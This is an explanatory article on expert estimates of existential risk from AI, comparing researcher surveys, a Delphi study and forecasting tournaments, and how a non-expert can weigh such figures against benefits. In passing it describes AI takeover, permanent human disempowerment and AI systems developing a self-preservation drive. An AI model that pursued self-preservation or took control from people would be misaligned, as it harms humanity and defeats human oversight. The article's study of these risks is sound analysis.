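# Expert views on existential risk from AI, and how a non-expert can weigh them against economic and individual benefits

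## What a non-expert is asked to weigh

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's future, such as people losing control over it. People have argued about the idea since the 1990s, at first mostly on online forums. Several prominent researchers now give probabilities for it, ranging from near zero to near certainty. Voters, officials and company boards have to decide what to do about AI, though few of them can check the reasoning behind these estimates. Many also want the benefits AI may bring, including economic growth, new medicines and help with their own work.

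### The dispute of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and posted his reasons on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", but he gave no probability for this.

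Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which studies whether AI systems will keep doing what people intend as they become more capable. Within hours he replied that Coxon was correct. CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, quoted his personal estimate that the chance of AI killing everyone is ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than the smartest people.

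Hubinger and Coxon were both warning about AI systems that nobody has built yet. In a follow-up post, which Hindustan Times quoted in *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, Hubinger called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from "recursive self-improvement", a process in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. Coxon told Fox News that the current risk of an AI takeover is minimal, but that one could come before the end of the decade unless development slows, according to the Polish broadcaster Radio Zachód in *Eksperci ostrzegają przed utratą kontroli nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Hubinger was also speaking for himself, and Financial Express pointed out that Anthropic has not adopted the figure as a forecast.

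The next day the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton about Hubinger's number. Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, and he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He called a 10% chance "not an unreasonable estimate", though he said nobody really knows how to give a sensible one. NDTV reported in *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* that he also said it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%.

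If nobody can estimate the risk, it isn't obvious from these remarks why 1% is foolish and 10% is fine. The most charitable reading is probably that a very low number would express unjustified confidence, while 10% allows for ignorance. Hinton came close to saying this in an October interview with the Guardian, which Common Dreams quoted in *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*: "The point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk." Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described a similar custom inside the labs of using 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, objects that such figures aren't scientific at all. It helps to know which outcomes the figures refer to before judging that objection.

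### The same percentage for different events

People in the field call these estimates p(doom), an informal name for a person's stated probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. Scribner (2026) noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society.

Extinction is the narrowest of these events. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, told a CNN reporter that he means "literally everyone on the planet dying". Existential risk includes extinction and also outcomes that people survive but never recover from, such as permanent disempowerment, in which AI systems run the world and humans no longer have any say. Forecasting studies use "AI catastrophe" for an event caused by AI that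 kills at least 10% of people, or about 830 million of the roughly 8.3 billion now alive. Such a disaster need not be existential, since the survivors might rebuild. A permanent AI takeover that killed no one would be existential but would not be an AI catastrophe in this sense. Some studies set a lower bar for "catastrophe", so the meaning of the word depends on the study.

Even without knowing anything about AI, a non-expert can see that extinction by AI can't be more likely than an existential catastrophe of any kind, because it is one form of existential catastrophe. Suppose one researcher gives a 10% probability of extinction, and another gives 10% for any permanent loss of control, including extinction. The second researcher's figure for extinction alone might be 2%, in which case their estimates of extinction differ by a factor of five even though both quoted 10%.

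Hinton's estimate, for example, has been reported as several different claims. In 2025 TechSpot reported that he saw a 10 to 20% chance of AI eventually taking control away from humans. Fortune gave the same range as the chance that AI wipes out humans after superintelligence is developed. Fakti.bg's *Geoffrey Hinton*, which drew on the Guardian interview, applied the range to extinction "in the coming decades", and on the BBC he accepted 10% for extinction within ten years. He may hold all of these views, or reporters may have paraphrased one loose estimate in several ways. Either way, someone who remembers only "Hinton says 10 to 20%" doesn't know which outcome or period the figure refers to.

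The version in Fortune also contains a condition. The probability of extinction *after superintelligence arrives* differs from the probability of extinction *by some date*, because superintelligence may not arrive by then. To use invented numbers, if a person thinks there is a 20% chance that superintelligence leads to extinction and a 50% chance that anyone builds it within ten years, the chance of extinction by that route within ten years is at most 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, also made a conditional prediction. Axios quoted him as expecting permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, in which case "most people could die", an outcome short of extinction. He gave no percentage there.

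Other well-known statements are even looser. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there is a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could cover many outcomes short of extinction. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that developers believe AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. At the extremes, Scribner cites the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, and Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, who says any estimate is a wild guess but doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

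News reports can also get a forecast's dates wrong. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to September 2036. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* changed this to "this decade", which ends more than five years sooner. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, it would come to roughly 1% a year, and to between 4% and 5% by the end of 2030. Hubinger may well not think the risk is spread evenly, but he doesn't address this in his post. He and one of his critics also refer to different dates. According to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026), Huang has insisted that there is virtually no chance of AI causing extinction by 2030. Huang plainly rejects the 10% figure as well, but a person could agree with him about 2030 and still share Hubinger's fears about 2036.

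### Three concerns and a proposed order

People have other worries about AI besides extinction, and they also have hopes for it. Axios observed that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centers long before extinction came up. Radio Zachód reported that Coxon and Hinton both pointed to progress in medicine and new drugs, and that because AI is so useful, Hinton doesn't expect its development to stop.

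A non-expert can sort these considerations into three groups: existential risk; total economic output, meaning how much an economy produces and how fast it grows; and AI's effects on particular people's health, income, learning, work and autonomy. Output and these individual effects often move together, but not always. A country's output may rise in the same year that a translator loses her livelihood, and a drug for a rare disease may save a few hundred people without noticeably changing national output.

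A natural proposal is to rank existential concerns first, economic concerns second and the concerns of individual people third. Putting existential concerns first is fairly intuitive, since extinction would also end any economic or individual benefits. Hinton makes the case by saying that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance". But "first" could mean that any reduction in existential risk, however small, outweighs every possible gain in growth or individual welfare, which philosophers call lexical priority. It could also mean that existential risk gets a lot of weight, but large enough benefits elsewhere can still outweigh it. Ranking economic concerns above individual ones also needs a defense, because a growing economy seems to matter mainly for how it benefits the people in it.

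### From a probability to a decision

Economists and philosophers often compare uncertain options by their expected value. To find it, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

A village of 1,000 people lies below an old dam, with a 10% chance that the dam fails and kills everyone. The expected number of deaths is 0.10 × 1,000, or 100. New drains would lower the chance of failure to 9.9%, which saves one life in expectation. Another village of the same size faces only a 1% chance of the same disaster, but a repair at the same price would remove the danger completely, which saves ten lives in expectation. A council that can afford only one of these jobs should pay for the repair, even though people in the first village are ten times more likely to die.

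The reason is that the value of an action depends on the risk reduction, the change in probability that the action brings about. As a formula:

expected benefit = (probability before − probability after) × size of the loss

By this rule, an action is worth taking if its expected benefits are greater than its expected losses. The level of risk limits those benefits, since no action can lower a 0.1% risk by a full percentage point. But even someone who accepts a p(doom) of 10% can't judge a particular law, pause or research program without estimating how far it would lower the risk and what would be lost. With AI, the losses may include medicines and income that come later or never.

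Everyday comparisons also go wrong here. Hinton told the Guardian that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, and Axios imagined Boeing's head of safety announcing similar odds for the next generation of aircraft. Both comparisons convey how alarming 10% is. But a passenger who stays off the bus cuts her own risk from 10% to zero and only has to wait longer at the stop. If one company stops building AI but its rivals continue, the overall risk may stay about the same.

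Coxon complains that people at Anthropic understand the danger and build AI anyway because they don't trust anyone else to do it responsibly. Their reasoning assumes that having Anthropic in the race reduces the risk. Coxon thinks the race itself is the danger, and he wants the companies to coordinate and perhaps to hold back further increases in capability for a time. He and a colleague who stayed could agree on a p(doom) of 10% and still disagree about whether to work there.

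The size of the loss, the other term in the formula, depends on whose lives count. Someone with a person-affecting view counts only benefits and harms to particular people, here mostly the 8.3 billion now alive. Someone with an impersonal view also counts the lives that would exist only if humanity survives. There could be so many of these lives that, on this view, even a tiny cut in extinction risk may outweigh very large benefits to people today.

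### What experts can and cannot settle

The problem therefore has a factual part and a value part. The factual part covers how likely an existential catastrophe is, by when, and how much a given action would change the odds. On these questions it can be reasonable to defer, which means adopting a belief because an expert holds it, without being able to check the reasons. Unlike most people, Hubinger has spent years studying how AI systems misbehave.

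The value questions are how much extinction matters compared with economic growth or longer lives, how much risk is acceptable, and who may decide to take that risk. Technical skill gives nobody special authority on these questions. If the choice were between accepting one percentage point of extinction risk and delaying new cancer treatments by five years, the preferences of an AI researcher like Hubinger and of a nurse would both deserve consideration.

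Public statements tend to mix the two parts. When Coxon writes that the companies are racing toward self-improving superintelligence, he is reporting something he was well placed to observe. When he adds that neither company "is acting responsibly", he is applying a standard of responsibility, which a reader can reject while accepting the report. Hinton's bus analogy also includes a judgment about how much risk is tolerable. A patient with a fatal illness may sensibly agree to an operation that has a 10% chance of killing her. One could reply that the patient consents and risks only her own life, while AI developers put everyone at risk without asking. That is a good ethical argument, and it requires no knowledge of neural networks. Deciding what counts as doom also involves a value judgment, because a person who includes permanent disempowerment has decided that it belongs in the same class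 as death.

The factual part also spans more than one field. In the piece Scripps News carried, Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar who sits on the Science and Security Board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, complained that "precious few AI people" know anything about nuclear weapons. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, argued in the same piece that making and spreading a virus able to wipe out humanity would be far harder than designing one. Soares answers that such details are irrelevant because a superintelligence would find methods no human has thought of. If he is right, knowledge of viruses and missiles matters less than a forecast of how capable AI will become. Otherwise, a machine-learning researcher's estimate of extinction rests partly on subjects in which the researcher is also a layperson.

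## What surveys of AI researchers found

Reporters quote Hinton and Hubinger because they are prominent and hold strong views, so their estimates are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. A survey can collect answers to the same question from thousands of researchers, including many who have never talked about extinction in public.

AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its 2023 survey is the source of the headline claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the full results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025.

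### The 2023 survey

In October 2023 the team wrote to everyone whose address they could find among people who had recently published at five leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in one leading journal (JMLR). According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, that came to around 20,000 people. The team offered respondents $50 each, and about 15% (2,778 people) responded. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk.

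Nearly all participants answered two questions that mentioned extinction. The first asked them to assume that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each participant got one of three versions of the second question, chosen at random. All three asked for the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", but they differed in the cause or time period they specified.

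| What respondents put a probability on | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances (general wording) | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the general wording, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

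The three versions in the lower rows come close to the definition of existential risk because they include permanent disempowerment, but none gives a probability of extinction alone. AI Impacts lists this among the survey's main weaknesses. It suspects that literal extinction is a small part of what respondents had in mind, since several wrote in other disasters when they had the chance. The headline "5% chance of extinction" is therefore a stronger claim than the researchers made.

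The third row is also odd. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, yet its median is twice that of the general wording. Some respondents may have found the risk easier to imagine once the question named a cause. Chance could also explain it, because different people answered each version and the shares giving at least 10% are only four points apart. Most people answer in round numbers, so a small difference in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10% if it brings the share answering 10% or higher to just over half.

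### Why the mean is three times the median

The median answer to the question with the general wording was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes in a comparison with its own results. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, so a few very high answers can raise it a lot.

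Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.4%, close to the real result. If the 80% answer were 20% instead, the mean would fall to 10.4% and the median would stay at 5%. Very low answers can't offset the high ones, because no answer can be below 0%.

So "the average researcher thinks there's a 16% chance" is misleading if it suggests that a typical researcher would say 16%. But the median doesn't reflect how worried the people in the upper half are. If some of them understand the danger better than their colleagues do, their answers deserve more weight than they get in a median.

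The question about long-run outcomes had the same median but a mean of only 9%. Respondents had to make five probabilities add up to 100%, which may have lowered the highest answers, since anyone who gave 80% to disaster had 20% left for the other four outcomes.

The answers to that question also suggest that most respondents can't be sorted into optimists and doomers. Grace and colleagues found that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of that group, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. A researcher can expect AI to go well and still think the chance of catastrophe is far higher than people would accept for a bridge.

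Researchers' estimates of the risk haven't consistently risen or fallen. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, even though their forecast for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047.

### The survey of December 2024

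AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026, so even these answers are nearly two years old. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the researchers' expectations in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

In a survey by AI Impacts, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment was 10% and the mean was 18%, based on 1,489 answers, according to the Czech technology site Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. About a tenth of the people contacted replied. The essayist Richard Hanania gives the same median and reports that a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more.

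The increase from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024 doesn't necessarily show that researchers' concern doubled, because the two figures may come from different questions. One of the 2023 wordings already had a median of 10%. AI Impacts says that it keeps its questions almost identical from year to year, but Smartmania doesn't specify which wording the new figures belong to. In 2023 fewer than half of the respondents got the general wording, while the new figures come from 1,489 answers, or 94% of the 1,580 people surveyed. They therefore probably combine all the versions, unless everyone got the same one this time.

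If they do combine them, the right comparison is with all three versions from 2023 together. Their combined median was 5%, and the numbers in the table imply that about 47% of those respondents gave at least 10%. That share only had to pass 50% to raise the median to 10%. Concern may well have grown, and the mean of 18% fits with that, but the median could have doubled even if only a few researchers in every hundred changed their minds.

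About three-quarters of the respondents put the risk at 1% or more, which would be extraordinarily high for a danger to the whole of humanity. They disagree widely about its size, with the upper quartile 25 times the lower one, and Hanania takes the quartiles to mean that the field "can't agree on anything". But the respondents do agree on some practical matters. In 2023, 70% wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, up from 49% in 2016.

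Researchers agreed much less about how fast AI should progress. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 what pace would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose somewhat or much slower, 27% the current speed, and 39% somewhat or much faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favor slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. The 2023 question didn't offer stopping as an answer, so comparing the two results doesn't show how far opinion has shifted.

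### Asking the people who are already worried

People who work on existential risk give considerably higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

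These people have thought about the question far more than most conference authors. But few people make a career of preventing a disaster they consider very unlikely, so the group would probably give high estimates whether or not the risk is high. The 59 also include only respondents who let the organizers publish their answers. And the question didn't mention AI, so it covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after civilization collapses. Another put extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment much more likely, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

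*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard University event on AI risk gave a mean answer of 50.5% before the event began, about three times the mean estimate of published AI researchers. The organizers adapted the general wording from the 2023 survey, changing it a little and offering ranges to choose from, but they also point to the obvious explanation that people chose to come. The gap is therefore weak evidence that AI is more dangerous than the researchers estimated.

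### A lower bar for catastrophe

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a different method, a three-round Delphi study, with 272 international experts in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, read what the others wrote, and can then revise their answers. This one covered 24 kinds of risk over the five years to late 2030, including cyberattacks, false information, unemployment and environmental harm.

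The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organizations and governments carry on as they are. The highest figure in the study's list of the most severe risks was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. These numbers look very high next to the 5% median for extinction or disempowerment, which had no time limit.

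The difference comes mostly from how the studies define "catastrophic". In the Delphi study, it could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as a global collapse of democracy. A million deaths is about one in every 8,300 people alive, whereas the forecasting studies' definition of an AI catastrophe requires the deaths of one in ten. A loss of $100 billion is about $12 per person worldwide. An expert who expects a ruinous series of cyberattacks before 2030 could therefore give a high probability of catastrophe in the Delphi study and still think human extinction close to impossible.

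Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their scale may treat some unequal harms as equally severe. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian government might belong with a hundred million deaths instead of one million. They also say that 10% is only a reference point, and that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks above or below it. The 24 probabilities can't be added together because the risks overlap. For example, a bioweapon designed with AI would count both as a weapon and as a dangerous capability.

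Still, unlike a single p(doom), the study offers a rough judgment of how much precautions would reduce risk. The experts also rated each risk assuming that people adopt practical safety measures, and the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five. Unemployment and inequality were among the five, along with weapons and cyberattacks, so the experts didn't think economic harm would be easy to prevent.

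### What researchers worry about most

Researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction also don't measure how much they worry about it compared with other harms. More than 4,000 researchers answered an open question from Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London about what one thing most worried them about AI, according to the website Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*. Of these, 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (11%), followed by misuse in general (10%), misinformation (9%) and job losses (7%).

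The website's title misstates this result. Each person could name only one worry, so the other 97% may include many who worry about extinction only slightly less than about something else. For example, a researcher who sees a 5% chance of human extinction and is certain that fake videos will damage elections could reasonably answer "misinformation". The 3% for existential risk also looks less negligible given that the most common worry got only 11%.

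The result also fits the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues showed 1,345 respondents eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, with 86% choosing substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 79% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 71% for worsening economic inequality. A catastrophe from a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh.

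Intelligibberish argues that questions about the probability of extinction steer people toward extreme outcomes, and that open questions bring out their real concerns. The argument has some merit, since many respondents might never have brought up extinction on their own. But open questions are also biased, toward concerns that are in the news and come quickly to mind. The two kinds of question measure different things, and a high ranking for misinformation isn't evidence that the probability of extinction is low.

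AI Impacts also criticizes how the London team found its respondents. It says the team had a 4% response rate, chose whom to contact by a process outsiders can't inspect, and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts is defending its own survey against a rival, but a 4% response rate leaves a lot of room for error in a figure as small as 3%.

### Does knowing more about AI safety make researchers more worried?

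Researchers might disagree because some know the arguments about AI risk and others don't. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by asking 111 people how well they knew certain terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as protecting themselves.

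Respondents fell into two groups. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that people can always switch off a badly behaved system and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. The other saw future AI as an agent that people might not be able to control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with safety terms. Still, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

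Field's sample is too small and uneven to show that skeptics simply haven't done the reading. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS conference, plus about 100 doctoral students and 20 or so of his LinkedIn contacts. He also wrote to safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship he was affiliated with, and they made up most of the safety researchers in the sample. Safety researchers were only about 9% of the sample, or around ten people, but they know all the terms and are very worried, so they could account for a good part of the pattern.

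One of Field's most striking numbers also conflicts with his own data. He writes in his summary that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his detailed results, 37% knew at least a little about it. The other 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it. The two figures can't both be right, though either would mean that most of these experts didn't know one of the basic ideas in the field.

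The direction of causation is also unclear. Reading about AI safety may make people worried, or being worried may lead them to read about it. The larger 2023 survey suggests that the link is modest. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole group. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers, according to AI Impacts. This doesn't refute Field, because thinking about a subject isn't the same as knowing its technical terms, but it suggests that ignorance explains only a small part of the disagreement.

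But the most concerned people in Field's survey knew slightly less about standard machine-learning methods than the rest.

### Objections to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of the 20,000 researchers who were sent the 2023 survey, but he declined to answer after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). He objected in particular to questions in which respondents had to assume the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, because almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion.

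He's right that a probability based on that assumption isn't a forecast. But only the question about long-run outcomes included the assumption, and it drew a smaller share of answers at 10% or above than the three versions that asked directly about extinction or disempowerment. So the assumption can't have produced the 5%.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen or what the AI could do. This objection is harder to address, because a respondent who gives 5% may be picturing a rogue superintelligence, an engineered virus or nothing specific, and there is no way to tell which from the survey.

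The answer format may matter even more than the content of the question. In a 2023 experiment discussed by AI Impacts, Ezra Karger and colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for their probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those from people who answered in the usual way. If AI researchers respond similarly, the 5% estimate may partly reflect a habit of thinking in whole percentages.

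AI Impacts replies that someone who really believed in a one-in-a-million risk would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. It also points out that the effect has been found only once, and that nobody knows whether the lower answers are more reliable. The first reply is reasonable for respondents who have a definite number in mind, but many probably don't. Someone with only a vague sense that the risk is "small but real" could answer 5% or one in 100,000, depending on how the question is asked.

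### Objections to the sample

About 85% of the people AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey didn't take part. Half of those who did put the existential risk from AI at 5% or more, but they make up only 7 or 8% of everyone invited. In principle, the people who didn't respond could all have thought the risk was tiny or all thought it was huge. The result describes AI researchers in general only if those people are broadly like the ones who responded.

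AI Impacts has some good evidence that the researchers who answered its survey are representative of those it invited. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few people quit when extinction came up. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of superhuman machines. People who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median estimate of the risk, 5%, so a high response rate among worried researchers can't have produced that figure. This is weaker evidence about researchers who thought the survey was silly and deleted the invitation. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why, but only twelve used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they didn't like what such research might lead to.

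Women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only around a tenth of the researchers. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia also replied less often. They gave higher estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment, so more replies from them would have raised the result.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey because she doesn't usually answer strangers who email her with extra work. She suspected that junior researchers, who get less email, were more likely to reply. She may be right, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the estimates. Her stronger objection is that the six venues left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, whose authors study harms such as discrimination. The survey defined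 "AI researchers" as people who publish at large technical conferences, and a different definition could give a different median.

Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts has received some of its funding from groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. AI Impacts replies that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so it has no need to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents. Funding could easily have affected which questions the team asked, but the questions are public, so anyone can judge them. It's harder to see how funding could have affected the answers of the 2,778 respondents.

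### Opinion and accuracy

The surveys show that many AI researchers take existential risk seriously, but they are much weaker evidence about the size of the risk. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and the same respondents gave inconsistent answers on matters closer to their own work. They gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better than humans by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. When the team asked for the year in which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, the answer was 17 years away, but the answers implied 34 years when the team asked for the probability by certain years instead.

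Surveying more researchers wouldn't fix this. The 2023 survey had almost four times as many respondents as the previous one, so it estimated the average view more precisely, but the researchers disagreed as much as before. Dietterich doubts that most of them did any careful analysis before answering, and he would rather see money go to studying each risk in detail. Superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, have given far lower probabilities of extinction than AI researchers have, and the number of researchers who disagree with them can't establish who is right.

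## What forecasting tournaments and expert panels found

Forecasters' track records might help where counting expert opinions doesn't. Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, but someone who is often right about the next two years may also have better judgment about the next eighty. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make predictions more accurate, has been testing this idea since 2022. It has also had people who disagree about AI argue with each other for weeks, which no survey does.

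### The tournament of 2022

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on it, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

Participants began by forecasting alone. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate online groups, and later each side tried to persuade the other. Each team wrote up the main arguments behind its forecasts, and FRI gave prizes for good explanations.

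It's hard to pay people for accuracy on a question that won't be settled until 2100. For dates after 2030, FRI used "reciprocal scoring," in which participants gave their own forecasts and also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The closest guesses earned the highest scores. This is meant to make participants think through the evidence that other careful people will find convincing, but it also rewards knowing a group's opinions, even if the group is wrong.

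Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives these median forecasts:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

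The experts' figure for extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Both forecasts are now dated, since participants last changed them on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. People still quote the results, sometimes wrongly. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Karger, who is FRI's research director, recalled the AI figures as 6% and 1%, which were the medians for extinction from any cause.

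The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only in a survey after the tournament, which asked them to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world with no existing spending. Hadshar suggests the answers differed because superforecasters saw AI risk as underfunded at the time. Someone can put the chance of extinction from AI well below 1% and still think an extra dollar would reduce risk most if spent on AI risk.

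The experts may not have been typical of their fields. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. People who already worried about extinction may have been more willing to stay. The AI figures also come from only about 30 experts.

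### Why so few minds changed

Despite the prizes and four months of discussion, neither side moved the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed. They think this is easier to do on distant questions, because nobody will be around to hold forecasters to their answers. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

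Another, more innocent explanation for the pattern in their forecasts is that they may expect AI to stay manageable for some years and then become very dangerous. That view would produce ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones.

Some participants blamed the format. One recalled in the comments that teammates often took more than a week to give feedback, and by then the participant had forgotten their own reasoning. Their team was "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another participant had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth.

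In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more intensive project, an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters and two of them domain experts. The concerned group came through referrals from the effective altruism community and from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

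Participants forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the study defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among skeptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Many said the arguments weren't what had changed their estimates.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The unusually strict definition doesn't explain it either, because the groups also disagreed about a less extreme outcome. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that more than 60% of people would die within a five-year period before 2100 was 1%, while the concerned group's was 32%.

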